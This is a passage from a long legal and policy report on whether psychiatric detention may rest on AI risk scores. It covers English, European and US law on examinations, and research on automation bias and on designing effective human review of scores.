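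Lane pointed out that the clinician may be a locum or may have taken over the case the day before. An admission needs two doctors' recommendations, whereas a renewal needs only one clinician's report and can last a year, so Parliament could hardly have wanted a weaker examination for renewals. He also considered evidence from the charity Mind, which had surveyed 1,914 people about remote mental health care. Some patients feared that their families could overhear them, and some autistic people found it harder to connect by video. He accepted that this evidence had limits.

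Finally, the trust argued that courts should read old words in the light of new technology. Lane accepted the principle but held that it covers only things everyone agrees the word includes, as a car is now plainly a "vehicle". There was no such agreement that a video examination is as good as one in person, though that reason could weaken as technology improves.

The part of Lane's judgment about delegation is likely to last longer. He concluded that Parliament must have meant "personally" to stop doctors from delegating the examination, because video did not exist in 1959 and nobody could have used the word to exclude it. A tablet that interviewed the patient at the bedside would be physically present, but the doctor would not have examined the patient.

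Cross (2023), the barrister who represented the government, notes that the trust did not appeal. The table sets out which steps need an examination.

| Step | Who acts | What the Act requires | Must they attend in person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending detention | Two doctors | Personal examination, no more than five days apart if separate | Yes (Devon) |
| Applying for detention | AMHP or nearest relative | To have personally seen the patient; an AMHP must also interview them | Yes (Devon) |
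| Renewing detention | Responsible clinician | Examination | Yes (Derbyshire) |
| Agreeing to a renewal | A professional from another discipline | Written agreement | The Act does not require an examination |
| Discharging a patient under a community treatment order | Responsible clinician and AMHP | An opinion that the patient meets the criteria | Undecided |
| Extending that order | Responsible clinician | Examination | Yes (Derbyshire) |
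| Recalling the patient to hospital | Responsible clinician | An opinion that treatment in hospital is necessary and that there would otherwise be a risk | The Act does not require an examination |
| Stopping an inpatient from leaving | Doctor or approved clinician (72 hours), or nurse (six hours) | That the grounds appear to them to exist | The Act does not require an examination |

A community treatment order lets a patient live outside hospital under conditions, and the clinician can recall the patient to hospital. Lane declined to decide whether making such an order always requires an in-person examination, because the answer might depend on the facts.

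#### What the 2025 Act changes

The Mental Health Act 2025 does not reverse either ruling. Ruck Keene's text of the amended 1983 Act still contains "personally seen", "personally examined" and, for renewals, "examine". Parliament knew about both rulings when it passed the 2025 Act, so its decision to keep these words strengthens the rulings.

Section 19 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* lets independent doctors interview or examine a patient by live audio or video link when giving a second opinion on treatment. The link must connect the patient with "the person carrying out the interview or examination", so a chatbot could not take the doctor's place.

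#### When nobody carried out a proper examination

A defective examination does not automatically free the patient. In 2020, a psychiatrist who was shielding from COVID-19 reviewed and extended a community treatment order by telephone, and the patient, known as PQR, later challenged it. In *PQR v Derbyshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust* (2023), the Upper Tribunal confirmed that the First-tier Tribunal has no power to rule on whether such an order is valid. According to Mental Health Law Online, the judge preferred to treat the extension as legally effective for the time being, because otherwise the tribunal could not have dealt with PQR's case.

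A patient who believes that a doctor merely signed off a computer's assessment may therefore need to apply to the High Court as well as the tribunal. Someone still in detention can seek habeas corpus, an order to release a person held without lawful authority. The Court of Appeal held in the 1990s that this remedy can be available even if the hospital managers reasonably thought the papers were valid.

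### Medical expertise under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights does not specify a form of examination, but the first condition in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979) requires "objective medical expertise" except in emergencies. The European Court's Grand Chamber still applied the *Winterwerp* conditions in *Denis and Irvine v. Belgium* (2021).

In *Varbanov v. Bulgaria* (2000), the medical opinion came too late. A prosecutor had Varbanov taken to a psychiatric hospital for examination without asking a doctor first. A police officer had heard from a neighbour that he was a troublemaker. The hospital's doctors concluded that he had a paranoid psychosis and was a threat to others. According to Mental Health Law Online, the Court still found his detention unlawful, partly because Bulgarian law did not require anyone to seek a medical opinion.

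If a detention began without medical advice, a later diagnosis does not make it lawful. A hospital therefore could not defend an automated detention by showing that the software's assessment of the patient was correct.

According to a case summary on the legal database Lexploria, the Court allows the medical expert's opinion to follow immediately after the arrest in urgent cases. If a person refuses to be examined, a medical expert must at least assess their file. This is less strict than English law, and it could make software more influential, because a program can read a file as easily as a doctor can. But a medical expert must still make the assessment, and it must reflect the person's present mental state, "not solely" past events. Virginia's checklist, which mostly counts old convictions, would fail that requirement however well it predicted reoffending, as would any score that a hospital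 calculated entirely from old records.

The Court does not appear to have decided whether software could itself provide "objective medical expertise". In its case law, it has assumed that the expert is human, and a state arguing that software qualifies would be asking it to read the phrase much more broadly.

### Independent judgment in the United States

In the US, state statutes determine who examines a patient, and they are often less strict than English law about requiring the examiner to attend in person. Florida, for example, lets a doctor give the second opinion needed for a longer commitment after examining the patient by electronic means. The federal Constitution sets minimum requirements for every state, and the Supreme Court has focused more on the examiner's independence than on their location.

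*Parham v. J.R.* (1979) was about children in Georgia whose parents or guardians had placed them in state mental hospitals. The Supreme Court held that a "neutral factfinder" must check each admission. That person must look into the child's background using all available sources, interview the child, and have the authority to refuse admission. The factfinder can be a doctor on the hospital's own staff rather than a judge, as long as the doctor is "free to evaluate independently" the child's condition and need for treatment.

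A hospital could breach this rule without automating anything, for example by requiring doctors to admit every child who scored above a threshold. The doctors would not be free to evaluate independently, however carefully they interviewed the child. Adults are generally entitled to a court hearing before a long commitment, so *Parham* is less help to them than it may seem. But the judge at that hearing relies heavily on the examining doctor, so it is also worth asking whether that doctor was free to evaluate independently.

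*Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982) explains why courts seldom overrule doctors. Nicholas Romeo, a man with a profound intellectual disability, had suffered dozens of injuries in a Pennsylvania institution, where staff also restrained him. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to reasonable safety and freedom from unreasonable restraint, but that a professional's decision is presumptively valid. A court may impose liability only if the decision departs so far from accepted professional judgment or standards as to show that the professional "actually did not base the decision on such a judgment".

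Hospitals will probably cite *Youngberg* to defend decisions that software influenced, often rightly. But the presumption protects a decision made by a professional, whom the Court defined as a person competent by education, training or experience to make it. A nurse who follows an instruction to restrain anyone with a score above 8 has not made a professional decision about the patient. The hospital could reasonably defend the threshold as a general policy by citing the judgment of the psychiatrists who chose it, but those psychiatrists knew nothing about this patient.

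*Youngberg* dealt with conditions inside an institution, not with the decision to commit someone. In *Rodriguez v. City of New York* (1995), a federal appeals court held that doctors making emergency commitments must use criteria that promise some reasonable degree of accuracy. A lawyer could use that ruling to challenge a score if nobody has measured its error rate at the hospital.

### New laws on AI in care

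Since 2024, several legislatures have restricted AI in healthcare. Few of these laws had detention in mind.

| Law | Main restriction | Does it reach detention? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | AI may support medical decisions, but medical professionals must make them | Yes, though only in general terms |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 (2025) | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients | Partly: the doctor's diagnosis, but not the court's order |
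| Illinois, therapy law (2025) | Therapists may not leave therapeutic decisions to AI | Marginally |
| Nevada, Assembly Bill 406 (2025) | Companies may not present AI as a mental health provider, and providers may not use it in direct care | Unclear, because it regulates care, not commitment |
| California, Senate Bill 1120 (2024) | Only a licensed clinician may refuse insurance cover on medical grounds | No |
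| Arizona, House Bill 2175 (2025) | An insurer's medical director must personally review such refusals | No |

Italy's Law 132 goes furthest in reserving decisions to people. Article 7 treats AI as a support in prevention, diagnosis, care and the choice of treatment, and leaves the decision "always" to medical professionals. Other articles keep public officials responsible for their decisions and reserve rulings on law and evidence to judges. Compulsory psychiatric treatment in an Italian hospital requires one doctor to propose it, another to confirm the proposal, the mayor to order it and a judge to validate the order. Law 132 therefore covers every step, although it does not mention compulsory treatment. It also does not specify how much weight a doctor may give a score, so a doctor who always agrees with the software might still appear to comply.

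Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or mental state, or produce treatment plans that no licensed professional has approved. Penalties run up to $10,000 per violation. In Illinois, a clinical psychologist can write the first certificate for an emergency admission, and a psychiatrist must then examine the patient. The act might cover the psychologist if a court treated the psychologist's examination as a form of therapy, but it would not cover the psychiatrist, because its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians.

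The insurance laws govern who pays for care. An insurer's refusal to pay may cause a voluntary patient to leave hospital early, but it does not authorise anyone to detain a patient or require a hospital to release one. Even so, Arizona's wording would be a good model for a detention statute. The medical director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Arizona patients therefore have more explicit protection against uncritical reliance when an insurer refuses to pay for their hospital stay than when a doctor seeks to detain them.

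### Whether existing law already bars detention by software

A patient's lawyer could argue that no new statute is needed, because the law already requires a qualified person's own judgment and someone who adopts a system's output has not used their own judgment. If both premises are true, a detention that merely follows a score is unlawful even when everyone the law requires to sign has signed.

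The premise about the person's own judgment is well supported for the main detention powers. Under the 1983 Act, each doctor must certify that the grounds exist "in the opinion of the practitioner", and the AMHP must "satisfy himself" that detention is the most appropriate way to provide care. Under the Code of Practice, nobody can tell an AMHP whether to apply, not even the local authority the AMHP acts for. *Parham* imposes a similar requirement on the doctor who admits a child in the US.

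In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. An English court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that was the housing minister's to make. A doctor who detains every patient to whom an AI system gives a high score has arguably handed over the decision in the same way.

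#### The objection from ordinary practice

One objection is that if a doctor may defer to a colleague, the law can hardly forbid deferring to a program that is right more often. Clinicians already rely on others' judgments when they use checklists, read colleagues' notes and accept laboratory results. The 1983 Act requires the responsible clinician to consult other professionals before renewing a detention. In the Upper Tribunal's *OO v (1) Central and North West London NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), a responsible clinician had supported a patient's conditional discharge for months. One business day before the hearing, he reported that he now opposed it, deferring to another consultant psychiatrist. The dispute was about whether the hearing had been fair, since the patient had not instructed his own expert.

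A clinician may lawfully rely on a source only if they can assess it and reject it. As *Hall v Semple* illustrates, a doctor may, and should, listen to a patient's wife, but her account cannot replace the examination, which might show that she is wrong. A clinician can assess a colleague's opinion by asking what she saw and why she changed her mind, and can assess a checklist score by seeing which answers produced the total.

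A strict version of this reply would prohibit too much. Few psychiatrists could explain how a laboratory measures lithium in blood, yet nobody thinks they act unlawfully by trusting the result. They know what the number means and roughly how often it is wrong, and they can repeat the test if the patient seems too well for the result to be right. Clinicians therefore do not need to understand how a model works, but they do need to know what its score predicts and how reliable it is for patients like the one they are examining. They also need evidence of their own to weigh against the score, and the freedom to disagree with it. Many current risk scores would fail the reliability requirement, even if they met the others, because the hospital has never tested them on its own patients.

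No court is known to have decided the point for an AI system. On balance, the argument succeeds against a detention in which the clinician added no judgment of their own to the score, but not against one in which the clinician examined the patient, considered the score and agreed with it, even if the score strongly influenced the decision.

These clinicians can be hard to tell apart. Suppose two doctors each visit the man with schizophrenia, who has a high violence score. One spends 40 minutes with him, finds that he is terrified of his neighbours and has a knife by the door, and recommends detention. The other asks three questions and copies out the score. Their forms may look much the same, and the hospital managers can lawfully act on an application that appears to be in order without further proof of the facts or opinions in it. There is a real risk that a doctor will just copy the score,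 because people often defer to software even when they are free to reject its output. A lawyer should therefore ask each doctor what they observed that was missing from the software's data, and what finding would have led them to leave him at home.

### Where the law is silent

The argument is weaker for the powers that do not require an examination. If software reports that a patient on a community treatment order has missed an injection, the responsible clinician can recall the patient without seeing them. The clinician must still form an opinion, and the Convention probably requires up-to-date medical evidence except in an emergency, but the 1983 Act does not require a visit. A nurse who stops an inpatient from leaving needs only to find that the grounds appear to exist and that no doctor can come immediately, and a ward alert could easily make the grounds appear to exist.

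Quarantine also falls outside most of these rules. *Winterwerp* concerns people "of unsound mind", and the Convention has a separate ground for detention to prevent the spread of infection. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court required that the disease be dangerous to public health and that detention be a last resort, but it did not require a doctor to examine the person first. Domestic law may fill this gap, as in England and Wales, where a magistrate makes the order.

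The 1983 Act's conflict-of-interest rules are similarly limited. They can disqualify a doctor or an AMHP but do not apply to a developer. A company that sells risk scores and also runs psychiatric hospitals could profit from admissions its scores contributed to, and the Act would not require anyone to tell the patient about the conflict.

The examination rules apply only once somebody considers the case, so they do little for people whom a filter has screened out. Under English law, if the man's sister is his nearest relative, she can require the local authority to have an approved mental health professional (AMHP) consider his case, even if software ranked her emergency call as routine. An AMHP who decides not to apply for his admission must give her the reasons in writing. Under the 2025 Act, this right will pass to the nominated person. A man who lives alone and has never nominated anyone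 may have nobody to use it for him.

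## Designing human review that can change the outcome

Human review means that someone with the authority to reject a system's output examines it before it takes effect. The law often puts a person between the software's output and the patient, but that person may agree with whatever the software produces. Developers and hospitals commonly present human review as the safeguard that makes a risk score acceptable. In studies, reviewers have handled wrong outputs poorly enough that a hospital needs to test its own reviewers before relying on them.

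### Approving cases, supervising systems and setting policy

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes three common forms of human oversight. A "human in the loop" takes part in each decision. A "human on the loop" watches the system run by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A "human in command" has the final say over what the system is for and whether to use it.

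| Kind of review | Example | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | A psychiatrist examines every patient with a high violence score before anyone applies for detention | A score that is wrong about this patient | A pattern across patients, such as more false flags for one group |
| Supervising many cases | A nurse watches a screen that ranks 40 patients and can change the order | A sudden jump in alerts, or a patient who is obviously in the wrong place | A single plausible mistake |
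| Setting policy | A hospital committee chooses the threshold and can withdraw the system | A threshold that is too low, or a use that no test supports | Facts about any individual patient |

Kandikatla and Radeljić would reserve remote supervision for low-risk systems and involve a person in each decision where human judgement can prevent harm in real time. Under that scheme, a person clearly needs to approve each detention. But detention also needs the scheme's other two kinds of oversight, because a psychiatrist who sees only flagged patients cannot know whom the system missed.

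In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since a company can use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, and the action must be feasible at the time.

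Any of these can fail for the man with schizophrenia. Suppose his violence score is high mainly because the police brought him in. If the doctor sees only the word "high", she lacks the reason for the score. If the reason is on the fourth screen of his record, she may not notice it. If she notices but does not know that the model counts police arrival, she may treat the score and the arrival as two separate warnings. If she sees the problem but only a consultant can discharge him, she cannot act on it. And if no crisis team can visit him at home until Monday, sending him home may not be realistic.

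### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which generally include AI that counts as a medical device. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people assigned to this task to

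- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

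Article 14 requires that reviewers be "enabled" to oversee a system, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch. A system could therefore satisfy the article even if the reviewers at a particular hospital accepted every score. The article also requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily stop a person from having it.

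The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Some policing and border control uses are exempt. Article 14 does not require two people to confirm a score that may lead to detention.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley gives a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, which could affect public hospitals.

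### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

#### Calling the police to a mental health crisis

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to detention. In 2021 the researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians online. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim, varied randomly.

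One group decided without AI. The others saw output from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had either left unbiased or deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw only a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or no flag if the model did not predict violence.

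The table shows how the odds of calling the police changed with the man's race or religion. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| What participants saw | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Others, African-American | Others, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

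Only the odds ratios for recommendations differ significantly from 1. If a clinician called the police for 30% of the white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that the clinician called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical experience gave no significant protection.

This result is useful because a hospital can easily change the wording on a screen. But flags may have been safer partly because people paid less attention to them. Participants without clinical training did not significantly follow flags even from the unbiased model. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable, in which case they might not have noticed a subtler bias. The study also stated each man's race explicitly, which may have made participants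 more wary.

A violence flag also involves a value judgement, because whoever sets its threshold has already decided how much risk is worth a doctor's attention. *Owning Decisions*, a 2024 philosophy paper, argues that a recommendation has to assume value judgements, whereas descriptive information leaves more of them to the person using it but can still favour some goals over others.

#### Biased diagnosis with explanations

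Developers often propose explanations as the remedy, on the theory that doctors can spot a bad output if they can see the reason for it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

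Accuracy without AI was 73%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the biased model still lowered it by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two biased-model results could be due to chance.

One version of the model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the explanation highlighted body fat as the reason. Clinicians could easily see that the model was relying on the wrong feature, but many evidently followed it anyway.

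#### Trials with newer models

GPT-2 was already old when participants saw its advice, but better models and better-trained doctors have not solved the problem. Although better models make fewer mistakes, the later trials found that doctors still tend to follow those that remain.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free suggestions. They chose the right leading diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91%.

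The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, but about 70% used them, according to the medical journal service NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the doctors from missing errors. A hospital that meets its duty to train reviewers therefore cannot assume that those reviewers will catch errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Seventy-two doctors with AI training were given six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each suggestion, a green, amber or red light with an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6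 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be as low as 1.4 or as high as 13.9 points.

The warning light suited this trial because the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so other models could spot them. In a detention case, several models might read the same false statement in a patient's notes and all give it a green light. Qazi and colleagues show that a case-specific warning can improve review, but the warning must come from a source that does not share the error.

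Newer work on explanations is consistent with the 2023 result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Also highlighting the parts of the scan behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

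All these experiments used written cases or images, with no patient present and no consequences for anyone. A psychiatrist who meets the patient may spot a wrong score more easily, but one working in an emergency department at night has less time and more to fear from releasing someone. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, note that direct evidence from psychiatry is still limited and think that worry about having to defend a decision may increase deference to software.

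A reviewer's rank may also affect whether they challenge the software. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon observed that junior doctors usually show signs of being wrong, such as sounding uncertain, while software can give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. The surgeon added that a junior doctor may not feel able to question it. Seventeen of the 22 participants raised a similar concern. Junior doctors do much of the work at night, when a hospital is most likely to rely on a score.

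### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

If reviewers often miss errors, a rule that requires a reviewer may do harm by making an unreliable system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after examining 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. He finds that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms, which most of the research contradicts.

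Green's second charge follows from this. An agency that could not defend using a faulty algorithm alone can defend it by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The rule then gives the public a false sense of security, while the agency and the developer can shift the blame for an error to a front-line worker who had little chance of catching it.

"The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (Green, 2022) proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or unsuitable for the decision, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer.

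One reply is that the evidence counts against careless review more than against review itself. The wording of the advice mattered in the police experiment, and warning lights helped the doctors in the 2026 trial. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily, and that bad arrangements give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose a template in which an organisation records who monitors what, with which information and with what authority. They tried it in four fields, including medical diagnosis and automated insulin delivery, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities. The template is therefore useful for planning oversight, but they did not test whether that oversight then prevents harm.

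The two positions are closer than they look. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube and colleagues also include the people who watch for patterns over weeks and can retrain or withdraw the system. Green wants institutions to do this kind of monitoring and correction too. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who must prove what, and when.

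Another reply to the suggestion that review is pointless is that detention law already requires it. Green is concerned with policies that add a person to make an algorithm acceptable, but the doctors and the AMHP were part of the process before the software was. If a hospital in England concluded that its reviewers were ineffective, it could not lawfully remove them, only remove the software or change how they use it. Green's warning still applies, because "a person always makes the final decision" is true of every psychiatric detention in England and so is no evidence that a particular score is safe to use there.

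Green's position on the burden of proof is right for detention. A hospital already has to know a score's error rate, and it should know as much about the reviewers it expects to correct those errors.

### Whether overriding a better system makes decisions worse

The opposite objection is that reviewers interfere too much. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%. If the doctor overrides the system whenever they disagree, every final decision is the doctor's, and accuracy falls to 80%. In a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. On this view, a hospital that encourages doctors to overrule a good system accepts less accurate decisions to keep them in human hands.

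Wilson and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy in decision-making tasks. It also lost accuracy where the AI was better than the person, and gained accuracy where the AI was not. This counts against the idea that adding a person to a good system always improves it. It does not mean that doctors with software do worse than doctors without it, because the comparison is with whichever of the two was better alone.

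Doctors may not remain better judges than software. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that studies often find language models as accurate as doctors at diagnosis, and sometimes more accurate. Software is also more consistent, whereas the evaluators in Virginia differed widely over similar cases. But consistency helps only if the advice is sound. In the computer simulations in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (2025), highly biased advice from an algorithm could lead to worse outcomes than equally biased advice from people, because the algorithm's advice did not vary.

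When applied to detention, the argument depends on several premises that often fail.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of human review. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, a reviewer who rejected every flag unread would be more accurate overall than the system but would miss every patient in danger. The hospital therefore has to decide how many unnecessary holds it would accept to prevent one attempt, and it can't derive that number from the system's accuracy.

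The argument also depends on the doctor and the system using the same facts. If the doctor only weighs the patient's history differently from a well-tested model, the model may well be more accurate. But the doctor may have learned an hour ago that the patient has a knife by the door, or that a threat recorded in his notes was made by another patient. An override based on such a new fact is much more likely to be right than one based on a hunch.

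Most importantly, it treats detention as a prediction, although the likelihood of harm is only one part of the legal test. Suppose the score correctly puts the man's chance of violence this month at 30%. If he agrees to restart his medication and his sister can stay with him, the doctor may accept that estimate and still decide against detention. It would be a mistake to record this as an "override" of a more accurate system, because the system estimated only his risk of violence, not whether he should be detained.

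A future system might address every part of the legal test, perhaps by interviewing the patient and comparing the services available. That would weaken the premise about prediction, but the law would still require a person to form the judgement, and someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies taking away the patient's liberty.

The argument still supports a useful limit on doctors' discretion. If a hospital has tested a model on its own patients and found it well calibrated, a doctor should have a specific reason for changing a 5% risk estimate to "high". The form should therefore have separate fields for the likelihood of harm, its seriousness and the alternatives, so that a later reader can see whether the doctor rejected the prediction or accepted it and decided against detention.

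### How much good reviewers can achieve

In the same example, the system flags 727 patients, of whom 30 will attempt suicide and 697 will not. To see what review can do for these patients, suppose that a flag leads to an emergency hold unless a reviewer rejects it, and that reviewers never reject a correct flag. In the table, a hold is "wrongful" if the person would not have attempted suicide, whether or not the hold was lawful.

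| False flags that reviewers reject | Wrongful holds | Correct holds | Holds that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 697 | 30 | 4% |
| 50% | About 348 | 30 | 8% |
| 90% | About 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 99% | About 7 | 30 | 81% |

Reviewers who reject 90% of the false flags prevent more than 600 wrongful holds but still leave more than two wrongful holds for each correct one. If they reject only 50%, nearly 12 remain for each correct one.

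Rejecting 90 per cent of false flags is also a lot to expect of reviewers. If they did so while keeping every true flag, their likelihood ratio would be 10, compared with about 8.6 for the system. They would therefore have to tell patients apart better than the model did, and among patients it had already classed alike. They could do this only with evidence the model lacked, such as a proper conversation with each patient, and would have little chance if they just reread the same records.

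Real reviewers will also reject some true flags. If they reject 90% of the false flags and 20% of the true ones, they correctly hold 24 people and release six who will attempt suicide. Review cannot help the 20 patients whom the system never flagged. Because the prediction covers three months, even a correct flag does not show that the person needs to be in hospital this week.

### Comparing the design choices

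#### Judging before seeing the score

A doctor can examine the patient and write down a provisional view before looking at the software's score. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians first chose a drug dose by themselves, then saw the AI's dose, and then an explanation. This order makes the software's influence visible, because the record shows which decisions changed and in which direction.

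The drawback is that a doctor who has committed to a view may dismiss a score that is right. The method also fails if the score is already in the referral letter or on the ward's whiteboard. If a flag prompted the examination, the hospital cannot hide the flag completely, but it can withhold the score. It can also send reviewers the records of some unflagged patients, so that they cannot infer from a referral what the system found. Those extra cases also help the hospital identify patients the system is missing.

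#### Written reasons and "human-in-reasoning"

Madeira and colleagues argue that risk scores "should not become warrants for restriction". They propose replacing a symbolic human in the loop with "human-in-reasoning". The clinician would have to understand what the AI's output is for and where it is unreliable, check it against the patient and the circumstances, and record the reasons for following or rejecting it. This duty would cover high-stakes decisions, including admission, discharge, compulsory care and the assessment of suicide risk.

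The proposal's best feature is that it requires doctors to give reasons whether they follow the software or depart from it. Many forms require an explanation only for departing, and a tired doctor will notice that agreeing is quicker and safer. Under human-in-reasoning, a doctor who follows a high score for the man with schizophrenia would have to write something like "he described a plan to stop his neighbours tonight and would not consider staying with his sister".

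The proposal also requires the developer to disclose the model's limits and the hospital to test the model locally. Without that information, the clinician cannot explain why the score should count for this patient.

It remains a proposal, and Madeira and colleagues call for research into its effects, including the paperwork burden. Giving reasons can also become a formality, especially if a language model drafts them from the same record used to produce the score. A hospital could reduce this risk by requiring at least one reason from the clinician's own examination.

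#### Enough time

Written reasons are of little use if the reviewer has only five minutes for each case. At 40 minutes each, 727 reviews would take about 485 hours. Over three months, that is roughly 37 hours a week, which would occupy one clinician full-time. At five minutes each, the reviews would take less than five hours a week.

A hospital that bought the software to save staff time will be tempted to shorten the reviews. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, and that people are bad at watching passively for rare errors. If the hospital doesn't have enough staff time for proper reviews, it should raise the threshold for flagging patients or use the flags for something less serious than detention. An overseer can check whether there is enough time by comparing the number of flags with the staff hours on the rota.

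#### A second opinion

If a hold requires two reviewers to agree, and each rejects 90% of false flags, only about seven of the 697 wrongful holds remain, provided the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer simply accepts the first one's conclusion, about 70 remain. Requiring agreement also misses some true cases. If each reviewer keeps 90% of the true flags, only about 24 of the 30 pass both reviews.

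If the two doctors and the AMHP in an English case have all read the same score, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The second doctor should ideally examine the patient before seeing the score or the first doctor's conclusion. Each reviewer also needs a defined task. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

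#### Planted errors

The trials suggest measuring reviewers directly by giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. A hospital should use invented patients or closed cases with the names removed, and never put a false score in a real patient's record. Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Some of the errors should be falsely low scores, or reviewers will learn that it is safe to reject high scores.

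A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch false flags. If they reject 45 of 50 planted ones, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. In the example, that range means roughly 30 to 150 wrongful holds. Reviewers may also be more careful with a case that looks like a test, so they probably do no better than the test result on an ordinary night.

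#### Tracking overrides

Unlike planted errors, records of overrides cover real decisions. They are most useful when the hospital breaks them down by reviewer, time of day and patient group. If doctors reject 30% of flags during the day and 2% at night, the gap is probably too large to be explained by differences between patients.

Reviewers who learn only from patient outcomes will gradually become more inclined to detain. A suicide attempt after a doctor rejects a flag is hard to miss, but when a doctor confirms a false flag, the patient is hospitalised and makes no attempt, so the hold looks like a success. To correct this bias, independent clinicians need to examine a random sample of confirmed flags as well as the rejected ones, without seeing the score. The AI Act's six-month requirement for keeping logs may be too short for this, since some patients will still be detained when the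 period ends.

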